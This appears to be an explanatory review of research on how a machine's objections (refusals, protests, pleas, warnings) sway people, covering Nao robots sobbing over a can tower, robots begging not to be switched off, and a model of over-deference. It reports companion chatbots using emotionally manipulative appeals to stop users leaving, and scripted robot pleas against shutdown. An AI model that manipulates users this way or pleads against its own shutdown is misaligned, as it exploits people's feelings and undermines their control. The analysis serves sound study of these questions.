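# How the form of a machine's objection affects whether people heed or override it

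## What is a machine's objection, and how can its effect on people be judged?

A machine objects when it signals opposition to a person's order or decision. The signal may be a robot's spoken refusal, a chatbot's reply or a warning box on a screen. Whoever receives it has to choose whether to heed or override it. That choice depends partly on whether the objection is right and partly on its form, meaning how the machine delivers it.

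*Sorry, I Can't Do That* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2015) describes an early case from Tufts University, a program that lets a robot refuse an order. A Nao, a small humanoid robot, stood on a desk. A person told it to sit down and then to stand up, and it did both. When the person told it to walk forward, its sonar found no surface in front of it, and it replied that it could not do so "as there is no support ahead". The person repeated the order, and the robot answered that it was unsafe. When the person promised to catch it and gave the order again, the robot walked forward.

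Repeating the order did not change the robot's response, but promising to catch it did. Its first attempt to walk failed because of a sonar reading, which the program stored as a fact. When the order was repeated, the robot made no attempt, because three rules now applied: moving a metre with no support ahead may harm the robot, an action that may harm anyone is unsafe, and any agent may decline an unsafe action. Under a more general rule, an agent adopts a goal if its role obliges it to and nothing permits it to leave the goal undone. The rule about harm allowed exceptions, and the promise to catch the robot supplied one. This was a proof of concept, and nobody measured how people respond to such a robot.

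### Kinds of objection, and the grounds for them

The Nao's reply was a refusal, an objection in which the machine does not do what the person asked. A protest has weaker consequences, however distressed it sounds, because the machine still obeys if the person insists. *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, by Briggs, Williams and colleagues, describes experiments in which a robot protested against knocking over a tower of cans but complied after three repeated requests. In a disagreement, the machine reports a different judgement from the one a person has already reached, as when a diagnostic program classes a skin lesion as harmless but a doctor thinks it is cancerous. A warning is a prediction that something the person is about to do will turn out badly. These categories overlap. The Nao, for example, refused and warned in a single sentence.

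A person overrides a machine's objection by going ahead despite it. A machine abstains when it withholds advice on a particular case. Abstention is not an objection, because it opposes nothing, but it is the obvious alternative when the machine's grounds for objecting are weak.

Briggs and Scheutz list five conditions that a command must meet, and a robot has grounds to reject a command that fails any of them. The robot must know how to do the action, be physically able to do it, and be able to do it now, given its other goals and their priority. Its social role must oblige it to take this order from this person, and the action must not violate any norm.

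Briggs and colleagues expect little controversy over the conditions of knowledge, capacity and priority, since nobody wants a robot that attempts what it cannot do. They expect more unease about role and permissibility, and defend both with examples. A robot needs to judge whom it must obey, or it might follow any stranger who says "follow me". It also needs to judge what an order allows, or it might rip a board off the neighbour's fence when a builder asks for one more plank. If someone orders a robot off a cliff, an objection alerts the person if the order was a mistake, and may protect the robot's owners if the person means harm.

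A person can also learn from the ground of an objection what would remove it. They can teach a robot that does not know how to do the task, wait for one that is busy, or fetch somebody with the right authority. An objection about permissibility is harder to remove, and doing so may require a fact the machine did not have.

### Four dimensions of form

Two machines can object to the same order on the same ground and still differ in channel, wording, stated reason and force.

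An objection's channel can be voice, text or body. A robot can speak, display a line on a screen, or back away from an edge and stop. The channel partly determines whether a person notices the objection. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists poorly designed interfaces and too little presentation time among the obstacles to detecting a cue.

When a flaw in a warning keeps someone from noticing it, they override it without considering it, and an observer can't distinguish this from a deliberate decision.

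Wording is the choice of sentence used to express an objection. A machine can phrase the same refusal as a rebuke, a statement or a question. Briggs and colleagues contrast a curt order not to ask for something with a long, polite request not to ask, which has almost the same literal content.

A machine may object without giving a reason, give an explanation of why it acted, or give a justification, which also names the norm or value that the action upheld. "No support ahead" is an explanation, and anyone can check it by looking at whether the desk ends. "It is unsafe" is closer to a justification because it appeals to safety, but it gives the person less to check.

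Force is how hard the objection is to override. The weakest objection is a remark that the person can ignore. A soft stop lets the person continue after a warning, perhaps once they have typed in a reason, and a hard stop blocks the action. Force can also vary with the person. In Briggs and Scheutz's program, the robot is normally obliged to follow a supervisor's order, but only an administrator can give it certain goals. Force is separate from loudness, so a polite message above a locked button has much more force than a siren that one click silences.

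### Politeness and face

Linguists have an established theory of wording, built for conversation between people. In *Universals in language usage*, Brown and Levinson (1978) found close parallels in how speakers of three unrelated languages construct polite speech. They explain these parallels by face, the public self-image that everyone wants to keep. Positive face is the wish that others appreciate and approve of one's wants and self-image, and negative face is the claim to act freely and without imposition.

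Face threat is the degree to which an utterance damages the hearer's self-image or freedom to act. Rejecting a command can do both. As Briggs and colleagues point out, it expresses disapproval of the desire behind the command, above all when the ground is moral, and it hinders what the person set out to do. Speakers have four strategies for handling such a threat, and according to *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) their choice depends heavily on the power dynamic, the social distance and the size of the request. A robot at the edge of a desk might use them like this:

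- Bald on record, with no softening: "No. I will fall off the desk."
- Positive politeness, which affirms the hearer: "Testing my walk is a good idea. Let's do it together from the other end."
- Negative politeness, which plays down the imposition: "I'm sorry to hold you up, but could I possibly turn round first?"
- Off record, which only hints: "This desk is shorter than it looked."

A hint spares the person embarrassment, but it may fail as an objection because they can take it for small talk and repeat the order. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) includes "Something feels off about this" and "I kind of disagree" among its examples of off-record, or indirect, wording. A hurried listener could miss either one. By contrast, *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that 90% of the chatbot refusals it coded were explicit.

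The theory may not carry over to machines in general. *Politeness cannot make up for robots' errors* describes the findings on robot politeness as mixed, and argues that face mainly concerns verbal communication, whereas much of the interaction between people and robots is nonverbal. A more basic doubt is that a machine can hardly threaten someone's face unless that person treats it, at some level, as a social being.

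### How people treat machines

In 1994 Clifford Nass and colleagues reported that people respond socially to computers. A desktop computer taught students some facts, tested them, scored the test and praised its own teaching. The students then rated the computer, some on the same machine and others on an identical one in another room. Those who used the same machine gave higher ratings, 5.6 against 4.5, as though they were being polite to it. Such results led to the theory that computers are social actors, which holds that people apply social rules to computers automatically, without believing that the machine is human.

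The original groups had only ten students each, and a later study did not reproduce the result. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the procedure with 132 people and found average ratings of 5.7 in both conditions. Heyselaar suggests that the effect may hold only while a technology is new, or that participants may have been polite to both computers because people now assume that computers share data. Participants in *One size fits all?* did not show robots the same consideration they showed humans, which is another reason for caution. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that the theory should still apply to chatbots, which are newer and give richer social cues than a desktop computer, but the desktop result cannot settle this. Because the effect may depend on novelty, an experiment on a novel robot in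 2014 may be a poor guide to how people treat a familiar assistant.

Apart from manners, people also differ in how much they defer to machines. Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on a system's outputs. The European Union's AI Act mentions it by name and requires providers of high-risk systems to enable awareness of it, as Laux and Ruschemeier explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a system's advice as inferior. Both can defeat human oversight. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes people who miss erroneous outputs because they over-rely on the system, and others who override accurate ones because they trust the system too little or are too confident in themselves.

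A more insistent warning may lead people who are averse to machine advice to heed it, but it may also make people who already rely too much on such advice even more reliant.

### Measuring whether people judge well

An objection is sound if the person would do better to heed it, and unsound otherwise. Soundness depends on the situation as well as on the machine's reasoning. The Nao's report of no support ahead stayed true throughout, but its objection became unsound once someone stood ready to catch the robot. People can sort moral objections into sound and unsound only if they agree on a standard. Similarly, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) argue in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* that an overseer can detect unfair outputs only relative to a chosen standard of fairness.

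Let h be the share of people who heed sound objections, and f the share who heed unsound ones. The rate of over-deference, or heeding an unsound objection, is f. The rate of dismissal, or overriding a sound one, is 1 − h. The difference h − f measures discrimination, and calibrated judgement means a large difference. The difference is 0 when people heed sound and unsound objections equally often, and 1 when they heed every sound objection and no unsound ones.

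The two shares correspond to the hit rate and false alarm rate of signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from a general leaning towards one answer. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) estimated both rates from ten datasets, with more than 41,000 judgements on matters such as skin cancer, deepfakes and fake hotel reviews. When the AI disagreed with a person and was right, people adopted its answer in 34% of cases. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own correct answer in 80%. So h was 0.34 and f was about 0.20, and discrimination was only 0.14. People leaned towards keeping their own answers, which made them less accurate because the AI was right in roughly three out of five disagreements.

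Whether a given h and f are good enough depends on how often the machine is right and on what each mistake costs. Let p be the share of objections that are sound, L1 the loss from ignoring a sound objection and L2 the loss from obeying an unsound one. The expected cost per objection is

p(1 − h)L1 + (1 − p)fL2

In this invented example, ignoring a sound objection does ten times as much damage as heeding an unsound one, so L1 = 10 and L2 = 1. Form A is a plain warning. Form B is more forceful, and people give way to it more often whether or not it is sound. Form C includes something the person can check. The last two rows of the table add a hard stop, which no one can override, and a machine that never objects.

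| Form | h | f | h − f | Cost at p = 0.2 | Cost at p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: plain | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.08 | 0.72 |
| B: more forceful | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| C: checkable | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| Hard stop | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| No objection | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 0.50 |

If one objection in five is sound, form A has an expected loss of 0.2 × 0.3 × 10 = 0.60 from dismissed sound objections and 0.8 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.48 from needless deference, for a total of 1.08. Form B is better, with losses of 0.20 and 0.64, for a total of 0.84. If only one in twenty is sound, form A is better, because form B reduces the loss from dismissed sound objections by 0.10 but adds 0.19 from needless deference. The break-even point is one in eleven, so the more persuasive form helps only when a larger share of objections than that is sound.

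The two added rows show that a hard stop produces a smaller loss than either A or B at p = 0.2, and that saying nothing does so at p = 0.05. People who can barely tell sound objections from unsound ones gain little from being able to choose which to heed. Form C produces a smaller loss than both fixed policies in both columns, but with these losses, the hard stop produces the smallest loss once more than about 23% of objections are sound.

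The formula leaves out the time that checking takes, which counts against form C. It also treats h and f as fixed, although a person who has met nineteen false alarms for every good warning may well stop listening to the warnings.

To estimate h − f, a study has to present both sound and unsound objections and record what people do. If every objection is sound, form B scores 0.9 against form A's 0.7, and the experiment cannot reveal that people defer to B too much. Ratings cannot replace a record of behavior, since a person may like a robot's manner and still override it, or trust a system mainly because it tends to agree with them. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

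Counting how often people agree with the machine doesn't measure its effect on them, because they may have reached the same answer independently. Most of the experiments in that review therefore had people decide first, then see the advice, then decide again. Refusals and protests are convenient to study because an order to a robot is already a first decision. But nobody can say whether a robot that pleads for its tower of cans is right, so researchers who use that plea in an experiment can count how many people gave way but can't tell whether they should have.

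## Do people give way when a machine protests or pleads?

Three small experiments at Tufts University used the robot that pleads to save its tower of cans. Briggs and Scheutz reported two of them in *Investigating the effects of robotic displays of protest and distress* (2012) and added the third in *How Robots Can Affect Human Behavior* (2014).

### The tower of cans

Each participant, a Tufts student, gave a Nao robot spoken orders to knock down three towers of aluminium cans, one blue, one yellow and one red. Knocking down one tower completed the task, but the briefing sheet said that knocking down more cans would test the robot more fully. Before the task began, the experimenter left the room on the pretext of checking a headset. The robot then placed the last can on the red tower, raised its arms and cheered. It pointed to the tower and told the student that it was very proud and had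 spent a long time building it. When the experimenter returned and carried the robot to the middle of the room, it asked the experimenter to be careful around its tower.

The robot knocked down any tower on command in the comparison group, but in the protest group it objected to orders to knock down the red one, in a fixed sequence. It answered the first order with "Look, I just built the red tower!" and the second by saying that it had worked really hard on it. At the third it said "Please, no!", knelt, put its head in its hand and made a sobbing noise. At the fourth it walked slowly to the tower with its head down, and it sobbed again around the moment the cans fell. If anyone broke off and sent it to another tower, it protested at least once more when they came back to the red one.

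All ten people in the comparison group toppled the red tower, while six of the ten who faced the protest did. Briggs and Scheutz used a one-sided test, which gives the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the direction they had predicted, and got p = 0.043. A two-sided test, which also counts equally large gaps in the other direction, gives about 0.087, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The one-sided test is defensible, since nobody expected sobbing to make people more willing to topple the tower. But the result is fragile, because if a seventh person had toppled the tower despite the protest, even the one-sided figure would have been 0.11.

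The protest had a clearer effect on what people did during the task. After the robot objected, eight of the ten sent it to a different tower. The other two had left the red tower until last, so they had no other tower to switch to. Some of the eight later had the robot knock down the red tower. On a nine-point scale of comfort with giving the order, the protest group averaged 5.0 and the comparison group 8.5. A few students tried to bargain with the robot, and one offered to help rebuild the tower, although the sheet listed only four commands that the robot understood.

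The second experiment tested 13 more students, with no comparison group, to find out what separated those who gave way to the protest from those who did not. According to the results section, eight left the tower up, but according to the discussion in the 2014 paper, six knocked it down, which would leave seven. One of the eight never gave the order and so never heard the protest. Discomfort did not separate the two groups in either experiment, but those who toppled the tower were more confident that somebody was controlling the robot remotely (7.6 against 4.4 on a nine-point scale). The experimenter was in fact steering it from outside the room. However, the students answered this question after the task, so some may have settled on the belief because it excused what they had done.

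In the third experiment, a second Nao watched the first one build the tower, and students gave their orders to the onlooker. It made the same protests on the builder's behalf ("Nao-7 just built the red tower") and sobbed in the same way. Seven of 14 students left the tower standing, which was not significantly different from the result of the second experiment. Briggs and Scheutz infer that the display of distress matters more than who has been wronged. They may be right, but with groups of 13 and 14, the data are compatible with a true difference of 40 percentage points between the two experiments. The students also rated the onlooker as more autonomous than the lone robot (7.2 against 4.9), but they did not give way more often.

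Across the three experiments, about half of the 37 people assigned to a protesting robot left its tower alone. Briggs and Scheutz conclude that protest and distress can move people towards more ethical outcomes, but nothing in the set-up made toppling the cans unethical. The experimenter had arranged the towers and asked for them to be knocked down. Briggs and Scheutz point out that the robot's claim to have built one was coherent, but the students had watched it place the last can, so they learned little from the protest and nothing about the cans from the sobbing. The students also lost nothing by sparing the tower, and Briggs and Scheutz doubt that many would have spared it if offered a sizeable payment for toppling all three.

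The researchers left the question of how people react to an unjustified protest for future work. A student who spared the tower may have been considerate, but the experiment gives no reason to think that sparing it showed good judgement.

### Switching off a robot that begs

An earlier study, *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007), tested pleading when more seemed to be at stake for the robot. People played the code-breaking game Mastermind for eight minutes alongside an iCat, a 38-centimetre robot with an expressive face. The robot's suggestions were either clever or poor, and its manner was either agreeable or pushy. Participants knew from their written instructions that they would have to switch it off afterwards, and that this would erase its memory and personality forever. When they were ordered over a walkie-talkie to do so, the robot began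 to beg. Participants switched it off by turning a dial, and its speech slowed as they turned, like that of the computer HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

All 38 people in the analysis switched the robot off. They took 34.5 seconds on average when it had been clever and agreeable, and 11.8 seconds when it had been neither. These times include the robot's spoken pleas, and the groups had only eight to eleven people each. Because every robot begged, the study shows how the robot's earlier behavior affected hesitation, but it can't show what effect the begging had.

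*Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018) tested the effect of a plea by varying whether the robot made one. The analysis covered 85 people, nearly all students, who each spent about ten minutes with a Nao robot, planning a week's activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. For half of them the robot was sociable, and said it had once eaten a pizza as big as itself. For the rest it was functional, and said only that the answer had been recorded. The experimenter then announced over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked. The robot then either stayed silent or begged them not to, saying it was scared that "it will not brighten up again".

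Thirteen of the 43 people who heard the plea left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who did not hear it. A difference this large would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times, and the experiment measured behaviour, so this is much firmer evidence than the tower experiments provide. Still, 70% of those who heard the plea switched the robot off.

The sociable robot was no more successful than the functional one. It was better liked, and people who liked it more reported more stress afterwards, but neither fact showed up in the decision. Hesitation among those who went on to switch it off had a different pattern:

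| Robot's earlier manner | Silent | Pleading |
|---|---|---|
| Sociable | 5.1 seconds | 6.2 seconds |
| Functional | 4.3 seconds | 14.4 seconds |

Horstmann and colleagues found that the effect of a robot's plea on the time people took depended on whether the robot had been impersonal, but they found no such interaction in people's decisions (p = 0.46). This does not support the claim in The Register's *Uptight robots that suddenly beg to stay alive* (2018) that people were more likely to comply with a plea from a robot that had been impersonal. A few very slow people could also account for much of the 14.4-second average, since its standard deviation was 15.4 seconds.

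The 14 people who left the robot on were asked why, and some gave more than one reason. Eight wrote that they felt sorry for it, and six that they did not want to act against its will. Three said they had been free to choose, two were curious whether it would carry on the conversation, two feared doing something wrong, and one was surprised. The two most common reasons, pity and respect for the robot's wishes, do not depend on any fact about whether the robot ought to stay on.

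The effect also depended on the listener's attitude to robots. Among people with strongly negative attitudes, the plea made no detectable difference to how long they hesitated. According to *It was Tragic* (Oberlender and Erel, 2025), *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction* (Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi, 2024) found that people with positive attitudes to robots were more likely to grant a robot's request not to be turned off, and people with negative attitudes were more likely to refuse it. A person's general liking for robots is the same whether an objection is sound or unsound, so it cannot help them tell the two apart.

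Oberlender and Erel's own experiment involved no plea. Forty students sorted screws for about two minutes in front of an industrial robot arm that moved as if it were following their work, then pressed a button to turn it off. When all its motors cut out at once, as they normally do, most described the arm as though it had died. When it folded slowly inwards first, most said it had gone to sleep. People evidently need little prompting to see a shutdown in terms of life and death. But only one person in 42 left Horstmann's silent Nao running, which suggests this way of seeing a robot rarely changes what people do until the robot asks them for something.

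### Paying to spare a robot

Participants in one of Marieke Wieringa's doctoral experiments could either do a boring task or shorten it by shaking a robot, and the longer they shook it, the less of the task remained. According to Radboud University's *Can you feel sorry for a robot?*, most people had no difficulty shaking a silent robot, but once it made pitiful sounds they chose the boring task. This is a better test of how strong the effect is than leaving a robot switched on or sparing a tower, because giving way here meant giving up something people wanted. The university gives no counts, so the size of the shift is unclear.

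They may have done this without believing that the robot could suffer. Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, found that people rated a robot as more capable of feeling pain when someone had harmed it than when nobody had. They found no evidence that the robot's ability to detect and simulate emotions changed this. The study measured how people rated a robot's mind, so it can't explain the choice between shaking and boredom. Its results do fit the tower experiments, where students' ratings of how humanlike the robot seemed did not predict who gave way.

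### Chatbots that object to a goodbye

Companion chatbots, which companies market as friends or partners, sometimes urge users to stay when they say goodbye. This counts as a protest here because the chatbot opposes the user's decision but cannot stop them from closing the app. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, audited six companion apps. In 200 conversations per app, a language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then said goodbye. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to these goodbyes contained an emotionally manipulative appeal, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced none.

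To measure how people respond to a chatbot's appeals, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4, then send a farewell. The chatbot answered with a neutral goodbye or one of five appeals copied from the audit, and people could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate study, 1,137 people read the same appeals in a written exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app, on a scale with a midpoint of 50.

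| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Time stayed | Further messages | Intention to quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretence of grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Plea of need | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

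Of the five appeals, the plea of need ("I exist solely for you, remember?") is the closest to what the robots said. It kept people longer than a neutral goodbye but for less time than any other appeal, and it made them much more inclined to stop using the app. The most effective appeal withheld something, without expressing distress, and people stayed to find out what it was. Readers rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but it did not make them more inclined to stop using the app.

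The extra time people stayed is a poor measure of whether they gave way in this experiment. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations in which people replied to an appeal, and in three-quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving. Among those who answered the plea of need, 54% replied politely, and some reassured the chatbot. About a fifth pushed back. Guilt did not explain the longer stays after any of the appeals. De Freitas and colleagues had partly expected this, because people have little obligation to an unfamiliar chatbot. The result may not apply to someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year. A further experiment found that it made no difference whether people had chatted for five or 15 minutes, but it tested only one appeal, the hint that the chatbot had more to say.

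Another limitation is that the experimenters told participants when to say goodbye, so nobody was resisting an appeal in order to sleep or work. The appeal was also fixed in advance, regardless of what the person had been talking about, so it could not reflect any reason for that person to stay.

### Other reasons for giving way

Pity is the obvious explanation for these results, and it was the most common reason people gave for leaving Horstmann's robot on, but the study designs allow several others, including surprise. Horstmann and colleagues think that people hesitated longest over the functional robot because its outburst clashed with its earlier behaviour and took time to make sense of. Every participant in the robot studies encountered the plea in a single session with an unfamiliar machine. If surprise explains much of the effect, the effect should shrink with repetition, just as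 politeness towards desktop computers may have faded once they became ordinary.

Participants may also have been trying to work out what the experimenter wanted. In the tower experiments, the briefing sheet favoured toppling more cans, but a student who had just watched a robot celebrate its tower might well have guessed that the experimenters were waiting to see whether anyone would spare it. Horstmann and colleagues asked people whether the loudspeaker announcement had sounded like a request or a free choice, and the average answer fell almost exactly in the middle of the scale. Some of those who switched the robot off presumably thought they were doing as they were told. In Bartneck's study, everyone obeyed a direct order to switch the robot off, even though its memory was supposedly at stake. The order may have contributed to this result, but the two studies differ in too many other ways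 to attribute it to the order alone.

Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024), in *More Than Trust*, warn against assuming that people comply for a single reason. They showed 46 people videos of robots giving instructions and asked why they would comply, not whether they trusted the robot. People mentioned the robot's build, its voice and how smoothly it moved, but they also drew on films and on details they had made up about the situation. In one video a robot asked the viewer to unplug another robot's internet cable, explaining only that there was a malfunction. Depending on which robot asked, 66% or 88% said they would do it. People were only stating what they would do, and the robots were giving instructions rather than objecting to anything. But if so many people will agree to a barely explained request from an unfamiliar robot, some of those who spared a tower may have been responding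 to being asked, with the sobbing adding little. No experiment here compared a tearful protest with a flat request to leave the tower alone, although Briggs and Scheutz proposed one.

### Whether machines should simulate distress

Briggs and Scheutz made a robot sob because refusing an unethical order may not prevent the act. The person can still get it done by other means, and if operators can override the refusal, something should discourage them from doing so carelessly. Most of Wieringa's participants agreed that robots should respond realistically to mistreatment, because this signals that violent behaviour is not acceptable. Wieringa also sees a use for emotional robots in therapy.

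The first objection to these displays is that they are meant to upset people. Briggs and Scheutz also worry about one-sided attachment, in which people spend time and care on a machine that feels nothing and have less left for those who do. Lonely people are more inclined to see human qualities in things, so they may be the most vulnerable. Briggs and Scheutz would prefer robots to display only the states they really have, but thought this wasn't achievable in the near term, so they asked designers to weigh the harm a display might prevent against the harm it might cause.

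Wieringa worries about who profits, and her example is a virtual pet that its owner must pay to feed. She wants governments to regulate when robots and chatbots may express emotions, but not to ban it outright. The companion apps suggest that her worry is justified. Their makers earn money from advertising, subscriptions and purchases, all of which grow when people stay longer, and the one app without manipulative farewells belongs to a public benefit corporation. That app shows that a companion chatbot can let users leave without manipulating them, though one exception cannot establish that the business model causes the manipulation.

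The argument for simulated distress depends on the robot being right about the order. Briggs and Scheutz themselves accept that a robot could misread a scene and wrongly detect an ethical conflict. It would sob just as it would over a real conflict, and a person moved by the sobbing would abandon a good decision. Simulated distress is therefore easiest to defend when designers have independent reason to think that most of the robot's objections are sound, or when the robot also reports something the person can check.

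## Does it matter whether the objection is spoken, written or comes from a body?

Every robot in the tower experiments pleaded aloud and had a head, arms and legs. Perhaps students gave way because of the voice or the humanlike body, and would have ignored the same words on a screen. Clifford Nass, whose students had been polite to a desktop computer, argued that speech leads people to respond to a machine much as they respond to each other. Many machine objections are written, and if students gave way because of the voice, we could learn little about written objections from the tower experiments.

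### Spoken and written protest

To test this, Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz (2015), in *When Robots Object*, repeated the tower task with 42 Tufts students. For half of them, the Nao spoke its protests as before. For the other half, it was mute, and its words appeared on a laptop in the room, with a crying emoticon replacing the sobs. The robot made the same gestures in both conditions, including kneeling and putting its head in its hands.

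Thirteen of the 21 students who heard the protest toppled the red tower, as did 10 of the 21 who read it. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, more than half the time (p = 0.54). This doesn't show that speech and writing work equally well, because a rough 95% interval runs from the written protest stopping 44 percentage points more people than the spoken one to its stopping 16 points fewer. The researchers assigned students to the spoken or written version on alternating days, and excluded 11 of the original 53 participants because of technical faults.

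Briggs and colleagues conclude that speech probably makes people slightly more hesitant than text, but more students toppled the tower after hearing the protest (62%) than after reading it (48%). Their conclusion comes from a Bayesian t-test, which estimates how plausible each possible difference between two groups is. They define the difference as the share who toppled the tower in the speech group minus the share in the text group, and report that the most likely values are below zero. Their own counts give a difference of about +0.14. The analysis may have scored sparing the tower as 1 and toppling it as 0, which would reverse the sign. Either way, the data do not show that speech makes people more hesitant than text, and if anything they suggest the opposite.

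The channel did seem to change why people gave way. Of the six students who spared the tower after a spoken protest and gave a reason, four cited the robot's emotional display and two cited its reluctance. All 11 who spared it after a written protest gave a reason, and ten of them cited reluctance, while one cited the crying posture. A split this uneven would be unusual if the channel made no difference (p is about 0.03), though it rests on 17 short answers given after the fact. Both groups saw the robot kneel, so the audible sobbing may well be what moved the first group. Pity and deference to the robot's reluctance apparently stopped similar numbers of people.

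Briggs and colleagues take the result as a sign that people respond to the justification that comes with a protest. The design can't show this, because it would need a comparison group in which the robot objects without saying why, and they acknowledge that they had none. Everyone who gave the order twice learned that the robot had just built the tower and had worked hard on it. "I just built the red tower" is also only loosely a justification, since it states a fact and the student has to supply the norm that one should not wreck what somebody has made.

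The laptop beeped before each message so that students would look at it. This was sensible, because the researchers wanted to compare how people respond to protests they have noticed. But outside a laboratory people often don't read written objections at all, so the results are less applicable there: the experiment removed the most obvious disadvantage of writing. The spoken protests were also at a disadvantage, because they came from the Nao's old text-to-speech software, which the researchers had slowed down to make it clearer. A current synthetic voice might well affect people more.

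### A humanoid and a wheeled disc

A year earlier, in *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks*, Briggs, Gessell and colleagues (2014) had varied the protesting robot's body while keeping the voice. They reused the version of the task in which an onlooker protests on behalf of the Nao that built the tower. The onlooker was another Nao for 13 students and an iRobot Create for 14. The Create is a wheeled base related to the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and the researchers had built it up to roughly the Nao's size. Nine of the 13 students toppled the tower despite the Nao's protest, and 11 of the 14 did so despite the wheeled robot's.

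The published p-value of 0.45 is one-sided, and the two-sided value is about 0.68. The more important limitation is that the study could detect only a large effect. In the wheeled robot's group, 11 of 14 people toppled the tower, so at most four of 13 could have done so in the humanoid's group for the difference to be detected, a gap of almost 50 percentage points. If a humanoid body persuaded an extra fifth of people to relent, that would matter a good deal in practice, but this study would very likely have missed it.

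A repeat of the original onlooker experiment also shows how noisy these experiments are. Half of the students spared the tower in the original, but when the humanoid group repeated it, four of 13 (31%) did. These two results, from the same robot making the same plea, differed more than the results for the two different bodies.

The students' ratings of how much the robot seemed like a person did not differ between the bodies either. But they rated the humanoid as more obliged to obey them (7.0 against 5.2 on a nine-point scale), which is unexpected if a human shape mainly earns a robot respect. Briggs and colleagues had expected a high rating to mean less regard for the robot's autonomy, but they suggest it could mean more, since people usually assign duties to those they regard as agents.

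What students did was more closely linked to whether they thought the robot was meant to knock down the red tower. Those who toppled it averaged 7.7 on this question and those who spared it 3.9, though they answered only after the task. One student spared the tower because they doubted the robot would ever comply. The robot would have given in after three protests, so this student had mistaken a protest for a refusal. If many people make that mistake, a protest will have more effect than its designers intended.

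### Moving the voice out of the body

An objection does not have to come from the machine that carries out the order. *I'm Sorry, Dave* (Takayama, Groom and Nass, 2009) tested this separation as a form of distancing, a politeness strategy that puts space between a speaker and an unwelcome message. Forty people worked with a robot to judge which items would be most useful for surviving in a desert. The robot either always agreed with them or sometimes disagreed, using the same arguments in both cases except for the verdict. Its voice came from either its body or a separate control box.

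People changed their answers more often when the robot disagreed, and felt more similar to a robot that always agreed. The substance of the arguments was the same, so whether the robot agreed or disagreed evidently had its own effect. This finding is limited, though, because a robot that always agrees gives people no reason to change their answers. People liked a disagreeing robot more when its voice came from the box. With about ten people in each of the four groups, the experiment was too small to settle whether the box also made the disagreement easier to dismiss. That would matter to a designer, because making an objection more likeable is no improvement if people override it more often when it is right.

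### In the room or on a screen

*Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (Haring, Satterfield and colleagues, 2021) provides a better measure of how long people will put up with an objection. Sixty people practised finding hostile vehicles in blurry radar images and could press a button to move on to a test when they felt ready. A coach objected the first four times they pressed it. The coach first said "Please continue with practice" and by the fourth press insisted that more practice was absolutely essential, in wording adapted from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments. The fifth press ended the session. The coach was a person, a Nao or a modified Roomba, either beside the participant or on a live video screen, and the researchers timed how long people carried on between the first press and the fifth.

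| Coach | Average extra practice |
|---|---|
| Human | 1,292 seconds |
| Modified Roomba | 588 seconds |
| Nao | 574 seconds |
| Any coach, in the room | 936 seconds |
| Any coach, on video | 700 seconds |

Again the humanoid had no visible advantage over the disc, although the data are consistent with a true difference of about four minutes in either direction. Having the coach in the room may have helped. The difference of nearly four minutes was just short of significant (p = 0.054), and became just significant (p = 0.047) when Haring and colleagues adjusted for how long each person had practised before the first objection. But these averages include the human coach, so they do not isolate the effect of a robot's presence. People also did not examine significantly more images with a coach beside them.

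The coach's case for more practice was also weak, given what participants could see. They saw a score every 25 images, which the experimenters had invented and set slightly above the pass mark, and by the third objection the coach conceded that their performance was adequate. Yet they practised for nearly ten more minutes when a robot urged them to. This looks like over-deference, and if presence lengthened it, presence made their judgement worse. Testing whether presence also helps people heed good advice would have required a coach that was sometimes right.

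Other research provides some evidence that physical presence matters. *The benefit of being physically present*, a survey of 33 experiments, found that robots were more persuasive and made a better impression in the room than on a screen. It assessed the direction of effects across many kinds of interaction, so it does not show how much presence adds when a robot opposes someone.

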